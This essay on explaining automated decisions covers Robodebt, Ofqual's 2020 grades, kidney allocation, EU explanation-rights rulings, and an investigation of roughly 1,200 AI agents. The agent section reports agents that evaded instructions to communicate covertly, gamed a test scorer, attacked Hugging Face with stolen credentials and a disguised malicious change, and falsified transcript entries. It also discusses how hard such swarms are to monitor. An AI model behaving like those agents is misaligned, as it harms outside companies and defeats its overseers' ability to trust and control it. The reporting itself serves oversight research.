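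Some organisations put a specialist between the model and the people who act on its output. *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King* (Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva, 2022) followed the Dutch police for 31 months while they introduced a learning algorithm that predicted crime. Intelligence officers had the job of translating its predictions for police managers.

According to Mayer and colleagues, police officers in this study found the reports increasingly hard to understand and came to depend on the intelligence officers to interpret them. Mayer and colleagues also list it among studies in which experts replaced a prediction with their own judgement. A manager who reads such a report can't tell how much of it came from the algorithm. The intelligence officers are then another component of the system, with a narrow interface of their own, and an explanation of why the police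 sent a patrol to a certain street would have to include what the intelligence officers added or left out.

A translator can also be wrong about the world. *Closing the Gaps on Inscrutability* (Rinta-Kahila, Someh and colleagues, 2025) studied three AI projects using an older framework that distinguishes three gaps in knowledge.

- The user may not understand the model. The consultant who could not see why someone with a good income got no loan had this problem.
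- The model may not match reality. The fraud tree in the loan system, which treats an old phone number as a sign of fraud, is an example.
- The user's own beliefs may not match reality. One of the seed sorters sometimes disagreed with the machine and then heard from buyers that the seed was good.

An interpretable model mainly helps with the first gap. It may also expose the second, if the reader knows the subject well enough to notice that a rule makes no sense. It does little for the third and can even do harm there, because an expert with a mistaken belief may reject a correct rule. The sorter learned of the mistake from the buyers rather than from an explanation.

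Rinta-Kahila and colleagues therefore think that, during development, data scientists have to explain the model to the experts and the experts have to explain their field to the data scientists, over several rounds. Experts sometimes find their own ways to work with an opaque model. In an earlier study they describe, radiologists looked at the scans again when an AI tool's results differed from their judgment, and this helped them use the results in their diagnoses.

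### Time to find out why

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, argues that managers who want staff to use explanations have to give them time to do so during ordinary work. Staff also need shared conventions about when to look into a result and for how long, and they need to know that colleagues and supervisors will appreciate it if they challenge the system. At the German bank, a consultant who doubted a refusal would have needed someone to ask and time to ask them before the customer left.

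Herrmann draws on two companies that use software to predict when machines will fail. In the chassis division of a German car manufacturer, the software at first used rules that staff had devised from experience to warn the plant operator when sensor readings crossed a threshold. Early tests produced many false alarms, and someone had to walk to the machine and inspect it each time. Operators began to save up the warnings and decide which were urgent. These rules are easy to read, but an operator who knows which threshold a reading has crossed still doesn't know whether the machine is about to fail.

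People at the company also disagreed about who should be allowed to change the system. Managers considered restricting this to a few selected users, because they feared that operators would alter the thresholds to avoid maintenance work. Operators thought that these users would be too far from the machines to judge. Whoever makes the changes, other people need a record of them so that, for example, a repair team that finds a warning cancelled can find out why.

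The other company makes pumps and monitors them for its customers. It uses machine learning to spot unusual readings that its older, rule-based software misses. For each alert, a data analyst works out which data caused it, and a service technician judges whether it indicates a fault or something rare but harmless. Explaining the alert takes both of them, because the analyst doesn't know pumps well enough and the technician doesn't know the data.

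Once the team understands an alert, they add a new rule to the older software, which can display the rule whenever that rule triggers an alarm. This turns a finding from an opaque model into an interpretable component. It only works for alerts that someone has explained, so the company still needs the opaque model to detect problems nobody has seen before. The list of rules will also grow, which will make the rules harder to explain together.

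The evidence for these recommendations is thin. The study of the car manufacturer included four in-depth interviews, and Herrmann presents the ways of organising AI as possible variations, some of which people at the companies had only discussed. No one compared the quality of explanations with and without protected time. The best support comes from the seed company, where regular meetings gave the sorters time to explain and a reason to get better at it.

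El Oualidi and Assar (2026), in *eXplainability Design Canvas (XDC)*, propose that organisations decide what needs explaining while they are still planning a system. Their canvas is a visual form on which different groups record what each of them needs explained. It is a design proposal, and another field study would be needed to find out whether it changes what a consultant tells a refused customer.

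## Inquiries into public systems that ran on simple rules

The German loan consultants had to explain an opaque model's decisions with a page of vague reasons. Other organisations have used rules that were easy to understand, but the people affected still could not find out why they owed money or had a low grade. From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government claimed debts from welfare recipients by spreading their yearly income evenly over the year, a scheme known as Robodebt. In 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, calculated school-leaving grades largely from each school's past results. Both systems led to official inquiries.

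### A year's income divided by 26

Australian welfare recipients report their earnings every fortnight, and the law bases each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office instead records the total that each employer paid them over a year or a stated part of it. Under Robodebt, software divided this total evenly among the fortnights in that period and treated the result as the person's income for each one.

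Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 on benefit, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 across all 26 fortnights, giving her an income of A$1,000 in each. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. An income of A$1,000 would entitle her to only A$75, so she appears to have been overpaid A$425 each fortnight. Over 13 fortnights this produces a false debt of A$5,525, and the department could add a 10 per cent penalty.

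The division is correct, but the assumption that she earned the same amount every fortnight is false. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the later inquiry, writes in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that the assumption is unlikely to hold for people who do not work standard full-time hours. It fits students especially badly because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide. In 2014, before the scheme began, an internal government analysis found that just over 95 per cent of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff calculated by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

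Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging, and usually did so with the recipient's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. The same arithmetic gave reasonable answers then because someone first checked the assumption of regular income, and Robodebt removed that check.

### From the tax record to the debt collector

Catherine Holmes led the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), which traced how the rest of the system worked. According to her overview, which barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces, Department of Human Services staff before 2015 reviewed about 20,000 files a year, those in which the tax record and the person's own reports differed most. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employers for details. Robodebt began with a plan to review 866,857 discrepancies, mostly online and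 with as little work by staff as possible.

| Stage | What the department did | Why recipients had trouble responding |
|---|---|---|
| Data matching | Compared employers' totals with recipients' fortnightly reports | An employer could state a longer period than the person had worked |
| Letter | Wrote to the postal address or online account on file, and deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number | Former recipients had often moved or stopped checking the account |
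| Proof | Asked recipients to disprove the tax office figure, sometimes for work five years earlier | The department's own website had told them to keep payslips for six months |
| Debt | Averaged the income of anyone who did not reply, could not explain the difference or confirmed the total | Nobody warned them that confirming a correct yearly total could create a debt |
| Recovery | Reduced current benefits, took tax refunds and sent in debt collectors | Many people first heard of the debt from a collector |

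In the 2015 pilots, about 60 per cent of recipients did not respond to the department, so officials could expect the full scheme to average most people's incomes. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

Holmes found that nobody could understand how the department had calculated the debts, because "the debt notices gave no explanation". If the notice had included one sentence saying that the department assumed she earned A$1,000 every fortnight, the woman in the example would have known at once that this was wrong. She would still have had to prove it, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had since closed. An explanation is therefore adequate for someone who wants to contest a debt only if it comes with a realistic way to do so.

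### Legal advice that went unheeded

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare law, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A briefing the minister signed in February 2015 noted that the plan would need a change in the law. The proposal to cabinet a few weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. Ministers who relied on that document could not have explained the scheme correctly either.

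Newspapers had explained averaging to the public by January 2017. By then the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had also described the errors in a letter to the responsible minister, but the scheme ran for almost three more years.

Officials defended averaging by saying that the department had always assessed income this way. They called it a "last resort" for people who had not supplied their own figures, and argued that the department could rely on the best evidence it had. They also reported that about 80 per cent of the first letters sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. This is weak evidence that the letters were right, because averaging had produced most of the debts.

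Holmes concluded that an average was not evidence of what a person had earned, even when the recipient did not reply. The "last resort" defence has some appeal, since recipients did get a chance to correct the record and an agency has to do something when people don't reply, but under its older procedure the agency asked the employer.

Several outsiders could have stopped the scheme. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017, Social Services officials first withheld the 2014 advice, then supplied it with a false account of how the department had dealt with the lawyers' concerns. The Ombudsman's report did not question whether averaging was legal, and ministers later cited it as proof that the scheme was sound. Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled individual debts because averaging could not prove them. The department followed those orders but kept averaging in all other cases.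 The tribunal did not publish such decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that averaging was not permissible, but officials never asked for a final version.

Two recipients then took their cases to the Federal Court. In September 2019, while those cases were in progress, the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November the government announced that it would stop raising debts solely on that basis.

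The government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million of it, according to *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026). It agreed in 2020 to refund or cancel the debts, and paid a further A$112 million after a 2021 settlement. The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the recipients' lawyers had not seen, and these led to a claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly broken the law. On 23 June 2026, the judge, Beach, approved a new settlement that provides up to A$475 million more in compensation. About 125,000 people will share it, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

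People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed payment of A$1,750 without further evidence. Others can take A$1,000 if they show that a debt claim caused them a loss. Anyone in either group can ask for an individual assessment instead. In October 2026, Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* listed the fixed payments as expected between October 2026 and March 2027, and the individually assessed payments as starting in mid-2028.

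### A-level grades without an exam

Most pupils in England who apply to university take exams called A-levels at about 18. The government cancelled the 2020 exams because of Covid-19. Ofqual, the exam regulator, had schools submit, for each subject, the grade each pupil would probably have achieved and a ranking of the pupils from strongest to weakest. In most large classes, the calculation used the ranking and ignored the teachers' grades.

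Suppose that over the previous three years 25 per cent of a school's biology pupils got an A or A* (the top grade) and 35 per cent got a B. In this year's class of 20, the first five pupils in the ranking get an A or A* and the next seven get a B. The pupil ranked sixth gets a B even if her teacher expected an A.

Ofqual then adjusted the school's past results for the earlier attainment of this year's pupils, mainly their GCSEs, the exams that pupils take at about 16. For each grade, the calculation was:

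this year's share = past share + r × (share expected for this year's pupils − share expected for past pupils)

The expected shares came from national data on how pupils with similar GCSE results had gone on to perform. The term r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual had. Suppose Ofqual had them for everyone, so r is 1, and the expected share of A and A* grades is 30 per cent for this year's class and 25 per cent for the earlier classes. The school's share rises to 25 + (30 − 25) = 30 per cent, or six pupils, and the pupil in sixth place moves up to an A. Her biology work is the same in both versions, and her grade rises because of GCSEs that she and her 19 classmates took two years earlier. In the last step, Ofqual adjusted grade boundaries to keep national results close to those of previous years.

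Past percentages are a poor guide for very small classes. In a class of three, a 25 per cent share would be three-quarters of an A. Ofqual therefore used the teachers' grades alone for classes of up to five, the statistical result alone for classes of more than 15, and a mixture of the two for those in between. It measured class size by averaging that year's entry with earlier ones. Teachers' grades were generally higher than the calculated ones, so the rule helped pupils in small classes, which are more common in private schools. The share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, compared with 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

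When the results came out on 13 August, 39.1 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Most of these were one grade lower, but 3.3 per cent of all grades were two lower and 0.2 per cent were three lower. Only 2.2 per cent were higher.

Ofqual published the method the same day in a 319-page report. A pupil who worked through it could learn exactly why sixth place led to a B. Her place in the ranking was the only information about her biology used in the calculation, so she would find nothing about her essays or practical work. An equally good pupil at a school with better past results could have received an A. Ofqual had largely settled how many pupils at each school would get each grade before considering who they were, like the teacher in Garfinkel's example who decided in advance to give a single A.

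She could also challenge very little. Pupils could not appeal for themselves, and schools' grounds for appeal were mostly errors in the data or past results that were a poor guide to this year's class. Evidence that she had worked at A standard all year would not have affected the calculation.

Ofqual argued that teachers' grades would have made the results far more generous than in other years, with about 38 per cent of entries receiving an A or A*, compared with about 25 per cent in 2019. It said this would have been unfair to other years' pupils and made the grades less useful to universities. This is a serious argument for some kind of adjustment, but it justifies only the overall number of As, and pupils wanted a justification for their own grades.

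On 17 August the government and Ofqual abandoned the calculated grades, and pupils received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told MPs in September that the fundamental mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the arrangement. In *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021), the Office for Statistics Regulation noted that all four UK nations had used different methods and all had withdrawn the results. That suggests the problem was grading people who had sat no exam, and that describing England's formula more clearly would not have saved it.

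### Three ways the explanation failed

The two cases are easy to group together as unfair algorithms, but the people affected lacked different things.

| Failure | Where it occurred | What could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation did not disclose the rule | Robodebt, in its letters and debt notices | A notice showing the assumed income for each fortnight |
| The organisation disclosed the rule, but the reason for the result lay in the data or the institution | A-level grades | The school's past results, the pupil's place in the ranking, and an appeal based on the pupil's own work |
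| People knew the reason, but it did not justify the decision | Robodebt, inside government from the start and in public from early 2017 | Someone with the power and the will to stop the scheme |

Failure to disclose a rule is the easiest failure to correct, although people sometimes have to go to court to see one. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The Department of Social Services' *6.7.1.110 Notice of debts* now requires a notice to give the reason for a debt and briefly describe the circumstances. The Inspector-General of Taxation's *How to tell people they owe the government money* (2024) goes further and tells agencies to show how they calculated the debt. "You were overpaid because you earned too much" might be accepted as a reason,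 but the woman would need to see the calculation to find that it included A$1,000 she never earned.

A fuller notice would not have made averaging lawful. After early 2017 many recipients knew what the department was doing, but it took court cases to end the practice. Explanation gave critics something specific to challenge, which they might not have had with a complicated model, but officials could still ignore them.

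People can disagree about whether the A-level grades were also unjustified. Ofqual's reason could satisfy someone who thinks stable national standards matter most, but not someone who thinks a grade should reflect a pupil's own work. Either way, the published method gave pupils no reason for their grades that related to their work.

Both systems led to inquiries because they failed, but most of the simple rules that governments use to set pensions, taxes and parking fines never do. Investigators also know the outcome, which can make early warnings look clearer than they were. This is less of a problem for the Robodebt evidence than for most, because the legal advice and the 95 per cent figure date from before the scheme began.

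### A rule that people debated before it took effect

Since 2014, the system that allocates kidneys from deceased donors in the United States has given each adult patient a score that predicts survival after a transplant. The score is based on four facts: age, time on dialysis, any previous organ transplant and whether the patient has diabetes. The 20 per cent of patients with the longest predicted survival get priority for the 20 per cent of kidneys likely to last longest. For most other kidneys, waiting time counts heavily, along with medical compatibility and distance. The formula is public, and patients can calculate their own scores online.

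In *Voices in the Code* (2022), Robinson describes how doctors, patients and officials argued over this rule for about a decade before it took effect. An early proposal gave more weight to the extra years of life a transplant would bring. Critics objected that this would disadvantage older patients, and the planners settled on the present compromise. A patient can therefore look up the rule, check the facts that went into it, and read why the planners chose it over the alternatives. Applicants for Australian benefits and English A-level pupils had no comparable record to consult beforehand.

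Some patients were still treated unfairly under the public rule. Patients who are not yet on dialysis start building up waiting time when their kidney function falls below a set level. Many hospitals estimated kidney function with a formula that gave Black patients a higher result than other patients with the same blood test, so some Black patients started building up waiting time later. The transplant network banned the race adjustment in 2022, and from 2023 it had hospitals correct the waiting times of the patients affected. The faulty estimates came from outside the allocation rule, much like the employment periods that employers supplied to the Australian tax office, but here the people running the system corrected the problem.

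Robinson's book recounts how people made the rule but does not measure how well patients understand it. Patients also see only part of the system. When a patient is offered a kidney under the rule, the transplant team can turn it down on the patient's behalf, and the patient often never hears about the offer.

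## The investigation of 1,200 AI agents after the Hugging Face attack

The AI agents that carried out an attack in July 2026 wrote out their reasoning as they worked. This gave the researchers who investigated the attack an apparent advantage over Catherine Holmes, who needed the powers of a Royal Commission to find out what Australian officials had known about income averaging.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software when about 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

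OpenAI let three outsiders study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. Their investigation, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), is a demanding test of how far readable components let outsiders explain a large system.

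### The transcripts and the message board

OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. They also had the agents' main message board, which contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, one person working full time would need more than 30 years to read them all. The investigators had six days at OpenAI, spread over three visits, so they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. These analysts, which mostly ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, searched the transcripts, classified what they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read the passages that the analysts picked out and some chosen at random. They also spoke to nine OpenAI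 researchers.

### Tracing a message to its writer and readers

Messages were often hard to understand on their own. In the first message on the main board, an agent asked for ideas about a bug with "no consumer". Its transcript shows that it had concluded its task was impossible because the rest of the program discarded the faulty part's output.

To recover this kind of context, the investigators linked messages to the agents that wrote and read them. For each stretch of a transcript, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, with a summary of what each meant at that point. Matching the lists showed what messages meant to the agents on both sides of the interface. However, the method identified about 110,000 seemingly different messages, far more than the agents had sent, probably in part because it counted messages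 that agents had tried and failed to post.

The transcripts did not include the time of each action, so the investigators estimated it from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times, hiding each in turn and estimating it. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the true time, but the worst was off by nine hours.

Tracing messages to their writers also showed how much of the record was missing. By the second visit the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They drew 100 messages at random and found that 15 concerned the attack, but could identify the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts held roughly 30 per cent of the relevant activity. It then searched for all the agents that had used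 the main board and supplied their transcripts. The investigators drew a new sample and had an analyst search for the source of each message.

| Result | Messages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that posted the message | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The investigators concluded that the agents in the larger set produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. The transcripts contained only a bit over 90 per cent of that activity, because many had gaps. The single miss in the sample of 100 is good evidence that the agents' share was above 95 per cent, because if it were exactly 95 per cent, a random sample of that size would have one miss or none only about 4 per cent of the time. But the sample came from one board, and some agents had also communicated through other channels, which the investigators think carried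 a small minority of the messages.

### Sequence, division of labour and stated motives

With both sides of the messages, the investigators could reconstruct most of what happened. An agent with an impossible task set up the main board on the evening of 8 July. The next morning it passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, which began assigning work to others. By 10 July most messages were about ways to fool the program that scored the test. On 11 July an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, and hundreds of others left their own work to join in. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board took part. Early on 12 July many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and the investigators do not know why. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

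The newer agent sent about 10 per cent of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

The transcripts sometimes showed whether agents had copied an idea or thought of it independently. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, and nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing about the first mailbox. Later, an agent inspected a mailbox and wrote that it would adopt the convention. Someone who saw only the messages might have assumed the idea had spread from the first mailbox.

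The analysts labelled the motives in the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one. Ninety-seven were trying to get information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were trying to get solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 were trying to help other agents. Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

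The agents had already worked out the correct answers, but they were interested in the scorer because a paper about the test had led them to believe it would also check how they had obtained those answers. Hundreds of agents attacked another company largely to learn about this check, which OpenAI's version did not have. A list of the break-ins could not have shown why the agents attacked, and Platformer credited the investigation with correcting its own earlier account.

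OpenAI's own technical report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were trying to find or steal solutions. The evidence partly supports both accounts, since most agents had both interests. When the analysts chose one main motive for each agent, about 60 per cent wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 per cent wanted solutions or records. METR's account is more specific, but the investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. The difference matters for redesigning the test, because hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them.

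Both reports link the behaviour to impossible tasks, and OpenAI's figures support what the agents wrote about this. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

### Causes the investigators could not test

A chain of thought can leave out things that influenced an agent, so the investigators needed experiments to confirm the stated motives. They could not run the most useful ones because the main model, which powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, was unavailable to them. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could see that an agent had read a message about its peers' attack before joining, but they could not remove the message to test whether the agent would have joined anyway.

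The agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. OpenAI investigated this itself by reviewing millions of runs from training and testing. It found that cheating had become more common during the training that led to the main model. In one task, an agent meant to recreate a hidden program copied it instead, and the training process rewarded the result. Serious unauthorised communication between agents also rose sharply. OpenAI believes this resulted from training models to cooperate through an official tool. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders would need the training records to test it.

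The investigation also did not cover decisions by OpenAI's staff. According to OpenAI, responders had noticed agents using an improvised message board on 27 June, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Explaining that advice would require the staff's records and testimony. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticises OpenAI's report for lacking self-reflection about decision making and safety culture.

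### False entries and unreliable analysts

Agents falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, and the agents wrote about deceiving the scorer rather than people. But the first search for deception missed these entries, and a later one missed a falsified entry by the agent that started the board. The true share is therefore probably higher, and the investigators could not rule out less obvious falsifications.

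OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. These logs may be different records from the transcripts METR examined, but the two reports do not make this clear.

The agents showed little sign of falsifying their chains of thought. This helped the investigators, because in several of METR's examples the agent wrote in its reasoning that a test had worked.

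A more general problem was that the analysts were unreliable. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early graph, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description. The first analyst to review the case did not make clear that this was deceptive, and a second suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, since the other agents had approved the change.

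The investigators did not catch an analyst lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. They could have learned more about the analysts' biases by having a different company's model read a random sample of the same transcripts.

### More text than people could check

Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied heavily on AI. He concluded that researchers lack good ways to understand or oversee large groups of agents. The AI analysts were about as capable as the agents they studied, so he could not assume they would see through everything those agents did.

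A person could read any message or passage of reasoning, but nobody could read the whole record. The analysts' reports were also too long. The investigators ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, but they did not have time to read and use much of the analysis from three of the searches.

A finding that an agent did something is much easier to check than a finding that no agent did. If an analyst reports that an agent posted a certain message, the analyst can cite the passage in the transcript, and a person can read it. No single passage can confirm that no agent tried to warn a human. The analysts found between three and six agents that had considered raising the alarm, but none of them did. A person could check those cases in an afternoon, but would have to read all the other transcripts to be sure there were no others.

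Researchers could estimate how many warnings the analysts miss by adding invented ones to copies of some transcripts. If the analysts found 48 of the 50 planted warnings, their failure to find a real one would be fairly convincing evidence that there were none, but it would be weak evidence if they found only 20. Planted warnings might be easier to spot than real ones, so the test could underestimate how many the analysts miss.

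### What OpenAI allowed the investigators to see

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI set the dates, supplied the data, and could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the chains of thought, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where noted. Their only payment was free use of the models. They also disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by the report's conclusions.

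Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt it gave the agents. METR gives only an outline of the prompt, in which OpenAI told each agent to use one particular weakness in the target software and warned that it would fail if it used another approach. Without the full wording, readers cannot judge whether anything else in the prompt encouraged the agents to cheat.

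OpenAI cooperated, and the extra transcripts it supplied greatly improved the investigation, but it could have refused to provide them. After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to continue with what they had if they could describe its limits. OpenAI at first chose the second option, so the investigators might have published a report based on about 30 per cent of the activity.

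The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. With that access, the investigators could have tested the agents' stated motives and OpenAI's account of the training.

The date range OpenAI set for the investigation also made the evidence harder to check. It ended on 13 July, but agents gained extensive control of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had significantly altered the messages, but they could not rule it out because they did not have the transcripts from those later days.

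## What courts and legislation accept as an explanation

OpenAI chose how much of its records outside investigators could see. Legislators and judges can remove that choice by ordering an organisation to explain itself, and their orders show what a society expects an explanation to do. Some rules require a company to explain a single component, such as a credit score, while others cover the whole decision. The difference matters when several components together led to an applicant's refusal.

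### When a credit score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. It prohibits fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has consented or national law authorises it. Where one of these exceptions applies, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to step in. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

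A lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score and described its methods in broad terms. It would not say which facts it used or how much each one counted, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

If SCHUFA had decided nothing, it owed OQ no explanation, and the lender could not give her one because lenders generally don't know how an agency arrives at a score. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. It held that calculating a score is itself a decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when it decides whether to offer a contract.

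The duty to explain therefore falls on the company that supplies the component, but only if the rest of the system relies on it heavily enough. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. A commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on this finding, and that a score is less clearly a decision without it. An applicant may struggle to prove the same about another bank, because the bank keeps the records of how often its staff depart from a score. The commissioners in Dane County agreed with the recommendation about 76 per cent of the time when they had the printout, which a European court might not consider enough.

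In the loan system, a fraud score above 60 always leads to a refusal, so the fraud company would probably owe the applicant an explanation. If the bank instead averaged scores from ten companies, it might not draw strongly on any one of them. In that case, none of the companies would have to explain its score, and the bank would know only the ten numbers. The SCHUFA judgment does not settle this case.

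### A refusal over ten euros a month

In a case from Austria, the CJEU said more about the content of an explanation. A mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy in an automated assessment.

Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything it had not already told CK, and lost in October 2019. It had told her that it gave certain social and demographic facts about her "equal weighting", but the Austrian court found that this did not let her understand how her score had come about.

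There were also signs that the information was wrong. The score that Dun & Bradstreet disclosed to CK suggested very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal rated her a bad risk for a payment of €10 a month.

A court in Vienna then had to work out what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who said CK needed at least the data used about her, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR entitled her to all of this.

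In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result. The judges compared the GDPR's wording in several languages. The information has to be useful in the Dutch and Portuguese versions, relevant in the Romanian, and important in the Polish. The English and German words can also mean that it is easy to understand. The judges treated these meanings as complementary and held that the main purpose of the information is to let the person give their view of the decision and contest it.

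Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets this standard by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company cannot use its system's complexity as an excuse. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how far different data about CK would have changed the result. *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a legal commentary by the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, calls this a good method.

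The words "actually applied" rule out a convincing substitute, such as the reasons some German loan consultants made up. They also mean that if the refusal in CK's case was based on a second profile, she has a right to see it, and Dun & Bradstreet must explain why that profile's result differed from the score the company had given her.

This is close to judging an explanation by what it lets its audience do. But people can't easily check a short, plain-language explanation. CK had reason to doubt hers because it contradicted the refusal. If the company had sent her a false explanation that was consistent with the refusal, such as that her income was too low, she might have believed it. The expert's longer list would have helped her discover that the explanation was false, although she would probably have needed another expert to read the list.

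Under the CJEU's ruling, a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to a court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) is concerned that companies may have to show their secrets to a court, and hopes they can reduce the risk by preparing a simple explanation that makes technical disclosure unnecessary. That would suit many applicants, but fewer judges and officials would then compare the simple explanation with the model.

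### Three explanations of one refusal

Under these two judgments, the applicant with the old phone number would learn much more than the loan officer told them. The fraud company could say that a matching phone number would have reduced the fraud score from 80 to 30. The credit company could say that one fewer missed payment would have raised the credit score from 530 to 575. If the officer only passes on the result, the bank has also made an automated decision, and could explain that approval requires a fraud score of at most 60 and a credit score of at least 560.

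With all three answers, the applicant could work out that they need both a corrected phone record and one fewer missed payment on file. With only the fraud company's answer, they would correct the phone record, apply again and be refused again. Neither judgment settles whether anyone has to combine the answers. The bank is in the best position to do it, but only if the scoring companies send it their reasons as well as their scores, and numerical shares like DeepSHAP's would not be enough.

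### The EU's right to an explanation of the whole decision

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires organisations to explain some decisions they make based on output from certain "high-risk" AI systems. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the text on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, the organisation must clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision and give the decision's "main elements".

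The GDPR right applies only when a computer makes the decision alone or produces a score that someone else follows closely. Article 86 of the EU AI Act has no such condition, so it can cover a decision by an official who weighs a score against other evidence. An honest explanation of that decision would have to include what the score contributed and what else the official relied on.

The organisation that owes this explanation may not have the information to give it. A bank can describe how it used a credit score of 530, but it needs the scoring company's help to explain how the score was calculated. In SCHUFA, the CJEU closed this gap by putting a duty on the scoring company, whereas Article 86 puts the duty on the organisation that uses the system.

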